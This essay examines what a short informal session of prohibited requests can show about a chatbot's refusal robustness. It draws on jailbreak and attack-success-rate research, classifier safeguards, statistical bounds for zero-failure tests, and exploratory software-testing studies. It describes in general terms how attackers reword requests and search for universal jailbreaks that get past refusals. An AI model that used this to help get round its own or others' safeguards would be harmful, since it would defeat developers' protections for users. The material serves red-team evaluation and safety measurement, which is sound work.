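# What informal user probing can and cannot show about a model's refusal robustness

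## Refusals, jailbreaks and what a short test can be a test of

Refusal robustness is how reliably an AI model keeps refusing prohibited requests when users try to get around its refusals. Developers and government institutes study it with fixed sets of requests, attack software and paid experts. Outside those settings, people often rely on informal probing, in which one person makes a short, unplanned attempt to get prohibited output, with no fixed sample, budget or scoring rule.

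A user might ask a chatbot for about twenty things that its developer prohibits, such as instructions for a nerve agent, working ransomware or a forged prescription. The chatbot refuses every time. The user rewords seven of the requests, mentioning a novel or a university course, and the chatbot refuses again each time. After half an hour, the user stops and concludes that the model is safe.

That conclusion may be true, but how strongly the session supports it depends on what the user means by "safe" and on some mechanics the user can't see in a chat window.

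### Where refusals come from

Some refusals come from training. Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further on requests and responses, rewarding the responses they prefer. For a prohibited request, the preferred response has usually been a refusal. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, points out that this kind of training may not explicitly encourage a model to treat the same request the same way every time.

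Some newer models are trained to do something less clear-cut than refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which went through refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which went through "safe-completion" training. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer is safe, so a model can respond to a risky question with only the harmless part of the help. In its *Safety overview* of the later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts both safe completions of unsafe requests and fewer refusals of harmless ones as progress. A user who asks such a model about a toxic chemical may get a paragraph of general safety advice, which is neither a refusal nor a breach.

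Developers also put filters around the model, called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block what looks prohibited. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two of these, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the output as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a single classifier that reads input and output together, because coded wording that looks innocent in a response is easier to recognize next to the question that prompted it.

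Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how these layers fit together in Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers for requests and outputs, and analyzes patterns of misuse afterwards. When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who misses the notice could attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5.

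Anthropic also set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. In biology this margin was so wide that Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A tester who asked five alarming biology questions at launch and got five refusals would have learned very little about the model's ability to recognize danger, because a homework question would probably have been blocked too.

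Users also don't all face the same safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse, and adds that accounts it assesses as higher risk are refused a broader range of cybersecurity requests. It has also worked on safeguards that take earlier conversations into account. The refusals one person sees may therefore not occur on another person's account. A user may even face a stricter system by the twentieth prohibited request than at the start.

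Chance also affects whether a model refuses. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a model has a 95% chance of refusing a prompt and otherwise helps, most people who send that prompt see a refusal and a few get help. The user in the session above saw one response to each wording.

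A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the draw. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, it ranges from 0.0 to 1.0 and defaults to 1.0, and even at 0.0 the results are not fully deterministic. Some models no longer offer the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the parameters that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores.

At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, yet answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, while doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch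 affects the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore change the answer, because a tiny difference in a total can change which token is most probable.

### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

A plain request is a prohibited request made without any technique for getting past a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses one notation for both. An attack is a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′, and a plain request is the special case in which τ leaves P unchanged. The user who mentioned a novel also applied transformations, but only the few that came to mind.

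Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get ambiguous requests or requests from the safety margin through, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines universal jailbreaks as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. Studies have no common threshold for how many requests a technique must unlock to count as universal, so each sets its own.

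Somebody or something also has to decide whether an attempt worked. That is the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use three automatic judges that differ in what they look for:

- A keyword rule counts any response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A classifier, which its developers trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gives each response a risk score.
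- A language model follows written instructions. It gives a refusal a score of zero and rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c). The combined score is (s + c − 2)/8, and anything above 0.5 is a success.

The last of these judges scores an answer with ratings of 4 and 3 at 0.625, which is a pass. A rambling answer with no apology can pass the keyword rule but get zero from the language model. In the informal session, the user was the judge, probably using something close to the keyword rule, and never had to decide how to count a half-helpful answer. Larsen labels such answers "partial", a category between refusing and complying.

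The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prohibited requests on which an attack is successful in the eyes of the judge. The name is a little misleading. As Chouldechova and colleagues observe, it suggests a share of attacks, when the figure is really a share of goals, and a goal may get many attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make the number of attempts explicit. ASR@1 allows one attempt per request. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. For K requests, with s(i, j) equal to 1 if attempt j on request i succeeds and 0 if it fails, the measured value is

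ASR@N = (1/K) × Σᵢ max[s(i, 1), …, s(i, N)].

Suppose a tester sends 20 requests five times each, and four of the requests get one helpful answer apiece. The estimated ASR@1 is 4%, because four of the 100 responses succeeded. ASR@5 is 20%, because four of the 20 requests succeeded at least once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule that counts a request only if every attempt on it succeeds, and under that rule the same responses give a rate of zero. An ASR is therefore close to meaningless without its number of attempts and its judge. The informal session had an ASR of zero, with one attempt on some requests and two on others, judged by an unwritten standard.

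### Three claims behind the word "safe"

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to fix three things before they read anything into an ASR: what counts as success, which population of prohibited requests the tested ones stand for, and under what conditions the attacker works, including resources and information. They call the combination a threat model. The user in the session had no threat model, and so "the model is safe" could be any of these claims:

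- The model refuses plain requests.
- The model rarely fails for ordinary users.
- No attacker with a given budget can get the prohibited output.

The plain-request claim, which is about what a model does when someone simply asks, is the most modest. It still needs to be tested on a range of requests, because a model may refuse every request about weapons but answer some about fraud.

The ordinary-use claim is about a rate across everything people do with the model, including long conversations, other languages, clumsy phrasing and questions that drift into prohibited territory by accident. "Rarely" needs a number here, because a failure rate of one in 100,000 conversations would be invisible to almost any individual but would produce a hundred failures a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

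The attacker claim concerns the worst case, and it makes sense only if it specifies the attacker's budget. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so even the developer of a heavily guarded model would not claim that no attacker could ever succeed. A budget can be a number of attempts, a sum of money or hours of skilled work. AISI uses the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

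For the same set of outputs, if the attacker claim is true, the plain-request claim is too, because asking plainly is the simplest attack. But a model can refuse every plain request and still fail against a technique that takes an afternoon to find. The ordinary-use claim can also be true when the attacker claim is false, because few users are attackers.

### Detection power and severe tests

A clean result, in which the model refuses every attempt, supports a claim only to the extent that the model would probably have complied with at least one attempt if the claim were false. Here, detection power means the probability that a test would find a particular weakness if the model has it. It depends on both the test and the weakness, so the same twenty requests can have high power against one weakness and almost none against another. The next section gives the formulas for a clean result.

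Karl Popper held that a theory earns credit by surviving severe attempts to refute it, and Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, has turned this into an account of statistical evidence. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with it, and there must be a high probability that the hypothesis would not have passed so well if it were false. Refusals in informal probing easily meet the first condition, because a safe model would refuse. The second is harder to meet, because it requires that a model with weak refusals would probably have done worse on the same prompts. Mayo also rejects the reading of Popper on which a sincere effort to find flaws is enough.

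*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) connects severity to the error probabilities of ordinary statistical tests. One of these is power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A negative result is evidence that no such effect exists when the test's power is high, but very little evidence when it is low.

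Mayo's worked example shows why the exact claim matters. Someone measures the temperature of a body of water 100 times and gets an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. If the true mean were only 151, the average would have been lower than 152 in 84% of such samples, so the claim that the mean exceeds 151 has passed a fairly severe test. For the claim that the mean exceeds 153, the corresponding figure is 16%, so the same readings support that claim poorly.

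She also warns against choosing between two hypotheses that leave out most of the possibilities. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it hardly establishes that 90% of swans are white, because it doesn't rule out other percentages. The user may have made the same mistake by considering only whether the chatbot would answer anything or was safe. Twenty refusals refute the first hypothesis without establishing the second, because a model could refuse plain requests and still give way to one particular technique.

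Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, critics whom Mayo answers, measure evidence with a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. They think the plan behind the data, such as when the tester meant to stop, makes no difference once the data are in. Mayo disagrees, and an unplanned session has no stopping rule to examine. The two approaches still agree on the main point here. If a robust model and a fragile one would both have refused all twenty requests, the Bayes factor is close to one and the refusals barely favor either hypothesis.

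Developers attach similar cautions to their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in discussing its alignment evaluations, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Those evaluations check whether a model behaves as intended, which is a separate matter from refusals.

The informal session can test the plain-request claim to some extent. A model that answered half of all plain requests would almost certainly have answered at least one in twenty tries, while one that answered one in a hundred would probably have refused every time. The ordinary-use claim is harder to test this way, because one person's deliberately alarming questions are a poor sample of what millions of people type. For the attacker claim, suppose the model has a universal jailbreak that an expert would need ten hours to find. The session would still have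 gone the same way, and a second evening of the same questions very likely would have too.

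## What twenty refusals in a row establish

The user in the example asked for about twenty prohibited things and got a refusal every time. Suppose that each of twenty attempts has the same probability p of getting prohibited help, and that no attempt's outcome has any bearing on the others. Each attempt then ends in a refusal with probability 1 − p, and the probability of n refusals in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

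If a model has a 10% chance of answering each request, the probability of twenty refusals in a row is about 12%. If the chance is 1%, that probability rises to 82%, so a session of twenty requests has only an 18% chance of detecting the weakness.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 20 attempts find a success | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
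| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

### The 95% bound and the rule of three

No number of refusals can show that p is zero, but they can make large values of p implausible. The usual cutoff is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After twenty refusals in a row, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability that the model answers such a request, is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. A model that answers one such request in eight is below that bound and would refuse twenty in a row about 7% of the time.

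The "95%" means that if many testers computed their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true p. It doesn't mean that this model has a 95% chance of having a p below 13.9%. To claim that, a tester would have to start with some assumption about p before the test.

A shortcut called the rule of three approximates the bound as p ≈ 3/n. It comes from taking logarithms of the equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is −2.996, or nearly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For twenty refusals, the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure. To get the bound down to 1%, a tester needs 299 refusals in a row (300 by the shortcut). A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a bound of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

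The rule is best known from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback revisit one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on the first 167 patients given a new agent lists no such reactions. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, and if the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

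Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Endoscopic surgery was growing rapidly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for samples of more than 30.

Engineers have to run very long tests to show that a failure rate is low. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software designed to shut down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings required it. The design allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands for a shutdown. To show this with 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure, and the parties settled on 5,000.

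Littlewood and Wright also consider what should happen if the software fails partway through the test. They count the earlier failure even after the fault is fixed, because software that restarts the same test often enough will eventually pass it, whatever its true failure rate. Their Bayesian version of the test initially requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software fails on the 1,000th, it must handle another 5,635 without a failure after the repair.

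Something similar happens when many people probe a model informally. If a thousand users each send twenty independent requests to a model that has a 1% chance of complying with each one, about 818 of them will see only refusals. Anyone who reads only those users' reports will overestimate how reliably the model refuses.

### What the tester believed beforehand

A Bayesian analysis does give a probability that p is small, but it requires a prior distribution, which describes what the tester believed about p before the session. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). A tester who starts with Beta(a, b) and sees r successes in n attempts then has Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The prior is roughly equivalent to a + b imaginary attempts, of which a succeeded.

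Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After twenty refusals it becomes Beta(1, 21), which has a mean of 1/22, or 4.5%, and gives a 95% probability that p is below 13.3%. This is close to the 13.9% bound because, as Littlewood and Wright prove, the Bayesian test with a uniform prior always needs exactly one attempt fewer than the conventional test. That is why their figures for the reactor are 4,602 and 4,603.

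The Bayesian version can also predict the next session. Under Beta(1, 21), the probability that the next k attempts all end in refusals is 21/(21 + k). For another twenty attempts this is 21/41, or 51%, so someone who began with no idea about p should consider a second session of twenty straight refusals about as likely as not. Littlewood and Wright prefer predictions of this sort to bounds because people want to know how well a system will perform. Even after 4,602 demands without a failure, the reactor software had only an 82% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one.

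All these numbers depend on the uniform prior, which gives even odds that the model answers more than half of all prohibited requests. That is a strange thing to believe about a commercial chatbot. Winkler and colleagues consider such priors highly unrealistic for most problems of this type. They also show that "uninformative" priors, which are supposed to have little influence, give very different results when the count of events is zero. With twenty clean trials, the 95% point can be anywhere from nearly zero to 13.3%, depending on which symmetric prior the analyst picks.

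| Prior | Mean of p before | Mean of p after 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 4.5% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common "uninformative" choice | 50% | 2.4% |
| Beta(1, 99), for someone who expects few failures | 1% | 0.8% |
| Beta(10, 90), for someone with solid evidence of a 10% rate | 10% | 8.3% |

The last two rows better represent real testers. Someone who has already seen a lot of evidence about similar models learns little from twenty more refusals. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they use a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk and which gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

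Quoting the upper bound to be safe can understate a risk. Winkler and colleagues warn against the habit with a case from Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the upper bound on the false-positive rate at 3/13,000, which implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. The average rate under a prior informed by medical experts implied 5.3%. Overstating the false-positive rate had made the illness look less likely.

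The same could happen with refusals. To be cautious, a tester might record an old model's failure rate as 13.9%. If they then measure a rate of 5% in the new model, they may report an improvement even though the old model's true rate was 1%.

Software engineers have worked on this problem for decades. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) combines random test results, a prior for the probability of failure, and information about which inputs the software will receive. Its formulas allow some inputs to be more common than others, and an analyst can adjust the estimate when assumptions about the inputs change.

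A simplified calculation shows why the inputs matter. Suppose that fifteen of the twenty refused requests were about weapons and five were about fraud, and give each topic its own uniform prior. The mean failure rate is then 1/17 (5.9%) for weapons and 1/7 (14.3%) for fraud. If people ask about the two topics in the same proportions as the tester did, the overall estimate is 8.0%. If nine in ten prohibited requests are about fraud, it rises to 13.4%, with no new test and no change in the model. (Both figures exceed the earlier 4.5% because two separate uniform priors are more pessimistic than one.)

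### Why twenty prompts may count as seven

The calculations so far treat attempts as independent. For the reactor, Littlewood and Wright call this a reasonable idealization, since real emergencies are far apart and the system has no memory of the last one. The assumption fits a chat session less well, because people reword the same request, stay on a topic that interests them and reuse a framing they like. If the model refuses one request for ransomware, it will probably refuse the next four, so those four refusals add less evidence than four refusals on unrelated subjects would.

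If a tester draws requests at random from a large pool and sends each one once, the formula holds with p as the average rate over the pool, even though some requests are much riskier than others. Feng and colleagues model this spread in risk with a Beta distribution. The formula stops holding when the tester draws one request and then sends several close variants of it.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size. Suppose n prompts fall into clusters of m similar prompts each. Each attempt scores 1 for a success and 0 for a refusal, so its variance is v = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Let r be the correlation between two attempts in the same cluster, and suppose different clusters are independent.

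The total score of one cluster has variance mv from the individual attempts, plus rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Together that is mv[1 + (m − 1)r]. Adding up the n/m clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed success rate:

v[1 + (m − 1)r]/n.

A sample of N independent attempts would have a variance of v/N. The two are equal when

N = n/[1 + (m − 1)r].

Suppose the user's twenty prompts cover four subjects, with five wordings of each, and r is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the twenty prompts count as 20/3, or about seven, independent prompts. With seven refusals, the upper bound is 35% instead of 13.9%. If the wording made no difference, r would be 1 and the session would count as four attempts, one for each subject.

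The figure of seven is approximate because the formula matches the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the probability of twenty refusals in a row. That probability depends on how the outcomes in a cluster are related, not just on their correlation. Suppose all five wordings in a cluster share a single outcome half of the time and are independent the other half. The correlation is again 0.5, but the bound is 27%, which is still about twice the figure for independent attempts.

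The user can't calculate r from the session, either. When every outcome is a refusal, twenty independent refusals look the same as four refusals repeated five times. The value has to come from another source, such as earlier tests that included some failures.

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address this doubt for safety-critical software. In their model, the chance that a run fails can depend on whether the previous run failed. An autonomous vehicle, for example, may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. They consider every prior that fits the few things an assessor is willing to assert, rather than choosing one, and report the lowest confidence any of them gives. Assuming independence can make reliability claims much too optimistic, although in some scenarios it does no harm.

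Surprisingly, they found that a growing record of successes eventually reduces confidence in the system if the assessor's initial confidence is too low. They also found that in some scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few. A likely explanation is that a system whose successes and failures come in streaks would also produce a perfect record during a long good streak. A few isolated failures would be evidence against such streaks.

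### The user's prompts and the attacker's

Correlation reduces the effective size of a sample. A more serious problem is that the sample may come from the wrong population, and sending more prompts doesn't fix that.

The reactor test worked because the utility had a simulator that could produce emergencies in realistic proportions. Its engineers listed the types of event, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, then assigned probabilities to details such as the size and position of the break. The 4,603 demands were sampled at random using that description, so the result applied to the emergencies that were likely to occur at the reactor.

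Littlewood and Strigini (1993) insist on this condition in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They point out that, strictly speaking, a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more dependable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's failure rate under one set of conditions from tests under another. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time.

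A fault like that hardly matters if inputs arrive by chance, but someone who finds out what triggers it can trigger it at will. An attacker searches for prompts that work instead of sampling from the ones ordinary people write, and after finding one may use nothing else.

This can be put into the detection formula. Suppose that a certain technique gets prohibited help from a model with probability s, and that the model refuses everything else. If a share w of the user's prompts happen to use the technique, the detection power of n independent prompts is

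1 − (1 − ws)ⁿ.

Suppose s is 80%. If one in a thousand of the user's prompts would use the technique, twenty prompts have a detection power of 1.6%, and 2,000 prompts have 80%. But if the technique never occurs to the user, w is zero and so is the power, however many prompts the user sends. The 2,995 refusals that lowered the bound to 0.1% would then do so only for the kind of prompt this user writes, and an attacker with the technique would still succeed 80% of the time.

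How much a tester can do about this depends on the claim. For plain requests, the tester can write a long list covering many prohibited subjects and draw from it at random. For ordinary use, a developer can sample real conversations. Attackers are much harder to sample, because they choose each prompt after reading the last answer and because a technique that would work may not exist yet. The practical alternative is to have capable people or software try to break the model's refusals, and to report how hard they tried.

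### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule has a simple form when the user finds no successful attack. Let B be the hypothesis that the model is breakable, meaning that an attacker with a stated budget can get the prohibited output. Let d be the session's detection power, the probability that the user would get the prohibited output and recognize it if B were true.

If B is true, the probability of a clean result is 1 − d. If B is false, take it to be 1, since the user has fewer resources than the attacker. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities, so

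odds of B after a clean result = odds of B before × (1 − d).

| Detection power | If B had a 50% probability before | If B had a 90% probability before |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 90% |
| 18% | 45% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

The 18% row describes twenty independent attempts against a model that complies with one attempt in a hundred on average. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the model was breakable should still be 88% sure after twenty refusals. Even with a detection power of 95%, which twenty casual prompts have only against rather crude weaknesses, that person should put the chance that the model is breakable at nearly one in three.

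A second clean session multiplies the odds by another factor of 1 − d only if it is an independent test. Sending the same questions again, or having a friend with the same ideas send them, adds much less evidence.

How much a run of refusals shows also depends on how hard the model's weaknesses are to find. Suppose a user gives a 40% probability to an easy weakness, which the session would catch 95% of the time, another 40% to a hard one, which the session would never catch, and 20% to the model being robust. After a session with only refusals, the probability of the easy weakness drops to 3%, while that of the hard weakness rises to 65% and that of the model being robust rises to 32%. The model probably doesn't have the easy weakness, but it is still about twice as likely to be breakable as robust, and if it is breakable, the weakness is almost certainly one this user can't find.

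The weak point of the formula is d, which testers can't work out from a clean result. To measure it, they need targets they already know to be breakable. Without that measurement, they have to guess how good their own probing is.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A chat window shows only whether an attempt worked. A tester with more access can also find out how close the model came to complying, which makes some extrapolation possible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to it will show a given behavior, such as revealing how to make a dangerous substance. A query that the model refuses nearly every time can still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

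The risk at large scale comes mostly from the worst queries, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse worst one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records, describes how such maximums tend to grow. Jones and colleagues apply it in these steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, which has 100 to 1,000 queries in their main experiments.
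2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

To see how the double logarithm works, suppose that in a small test the top one in ten queries reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ and the top one in a hundred reaches 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase does the same, so the one-in-a-thousand query has an exponent of −1.8, or a probability of 1.6%. The one-in-10,000 query reaches 8%, and the one-in-100,000 query reaches 22%. No query in the small test was likely to produce harmful output on a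 single try, but the forecast is that a large deployment will include one that does so more than a fifth of the time.

The method also covers what Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of many queries produces a harmful response. They found that this risk can be high even when each query's probability is low. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

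For their main misuse experiments, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities. They then used a much smaller set of queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to produce the harmful output, and compared the forecast with the true value.

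The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for those that went from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance. The method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large were small in absolute terms.

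A smaller experiment came closer to real jailbreaking. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each response contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In cases where no query in the small set worked more than half the time but some query in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and a small set may not include queries extreme enough for the line to be straight. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running them all. Most importantly for refusals, the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Real attackers may adapt to the model's responses, which their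 simulated attackers don't do.

The user with twenty refusals couldn't apply the method. One response per prompt is too few to estimate a probability of one in 10,000, and a chat window doesn't display token probabilities. Sending each prompt 100 times would take 2,000 messages, and the ten highest scores would still be half of the sample, too large a share to represent its extreme end.

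## How many defects exploratory testers find in a session

For decades, software engineers have measured how much testers find by deliberately inserting defects into a program, which they call seeding. They then give the program to testers and count the defects the testers find.

Some of these experiments cover exploratory testing, in which the tester designs and runs tests at the same time and uses each result to choose the next one. The alternative is to follow test cases written in advance, which list the steps and expected result. Informal probing resembles exploratory testing, but the testers in these experiments had more help than someone at a chat window. They had a user manual and a short brief that listed the features to cover and suggested things to try.

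### Three experiments with one text editor

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius ran the first controlled comparison of exploratory and test-case-based testing in 2007, and *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* (Itkonen, 2011) gives the results in detail. Each of 79 software engineering students tested jEdit, an open-source text editor, in two 90-minute sessions. They explored one set of features and tested another using test cases they had written beforehand. One set had 25 seeded defects and the other had 24, in addition to the program's real defects.

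Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students from a later year of the same course. This time the students worked on their own over a few weeks, with no time limit. Each explored one half of the second feature set and used test cases on the other half.

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, again used 90-minute sessions and the first feature set. They ran four experiments, one with 46 students and three with 24 industry practitioners in total. Half of the participants did exploratory testing, while the other half had to write and run test cases within the same 90 minutes.

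| Experiment | Defects per tester, exploring | Defects per tester, test cases | Share of known defects one explorer found | False reports per tester, exploring / test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 study | 7.04 | 6.37 | 14% to 16% | 1.03 / 2.08 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 5.47 | 6.06 | about 24% | 1.84 / 2.90 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 8.34 | 1.83 | at most 19% | 0.77 / 1.26 |

The shares are calculated from the published counts. In the second feature set, the researchers eventually identified 48 defects, and the 2007 explorers found an average of 7.8 of them each, or 16%. For the first set, the total is the 44 defects that the 2007 explorers found between them. All the shares are somewhat too high, because the totals leave out defects that nobody found.

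False reports are duplicates, reports that the researchers couldn't understand, and reports of defects that didn't exist. Exploratory testers made fewer of them than testers who followed test cases in all three experiments, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the last one. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people who follow test cases report each mismatch with the script without thinking about what causes it.

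Experiments comparing exploratory testing with test cases got different results mostly because they counted testing time differently. The 2007 study and its replication found small differences in opposite directions, neither statistically significant, while Afzal and colleagues found that explorers detected more than four times as many defects as test-case users. In the 2007 study, the 90-minute sessions didn't include the average of seven hours that students had already spent writing test cases. In the replication, test-case users spent 14 hours writing test cases and five running them, while explorers spent 4.6 hours testing. Counting all of that time, explorers in the replication found 1.49 defects an hour and test-case users 0.33, a ratio of 4.5 to 1, close to the 4.6 to 1 in Afzal and colleagues' experiments.

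The lack of a script is a poor reason to dismiss informal probing. If someone has only half an hour, improvising is probably a better use of it than writing a plan. But one person finds little with either method. In a program with dozens of known defects, a typical exploratory tester missed more than four-fifths of them in 90 minutes.

Explorers mostly found easy defects. About 80% of their finds in 2007 were visible at once or needed a single action or input to trigger, and fewer than 4% needed a combination of three. In Afzal and colleagues' experiments, those figures were 65% and 10%. jEdit may have had few hard defects to find. A jailbreak that works only when a prompt combines several elements would probably count as a hard defect.

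In the replication, exploratory testers who worked longer did not clearly find more defects. They spent from one to 13 hours, and the correlation between hours spent and defects found was 0.025. An extra hour could still help a given tester, because slower or less confident testers may have chosen to spend longer. Among testers who used test cases, the correlation between time spent running them and defects found was 0.45.

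Explorers also could not tell how well they had done in a short session. Students in the 2007 study rated how useful each approach had been for finding defects, and their ratings of exploring did not correlate significantly with the number they had found (a rank correlation of −0.06). Without a time limit, the correlation rose to 0.24, which is still weak. Someone who feels they tested a chatbot thoroughly in half an hour may be no better at judging how well they did.

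### Were the testers too inexperienced?

In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Michael Bolton, who teaches exploratory testing, argues that the 2007 study has serious problems even though its results favor his approach. Of the 79 students, 63 had never tested software before, and only four had any training in it before the course. Bolton found no mention of training in exploration, and compares the study to watching novice jugglers, who would drop about as many balls as knives. He also objects that the researchers counted little besides defects, although testers learn other useful things about a product, and that the students had no second session in which to use what they learned in the first. For him, the most serious problem is that the study's measure of efficiency leaves out the seven hours of preparation.

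Readers disagreed about this in the comments. One agreed that a study of the wrong population is invalid however good its numbers are, and compared it to using a flawless experiment on kittens to manage software testers. Another replied that computer science students are hardly people off the street, called some of Bolton's argument a sales pitch, and said the study was the only data available to show a skeptical employer.

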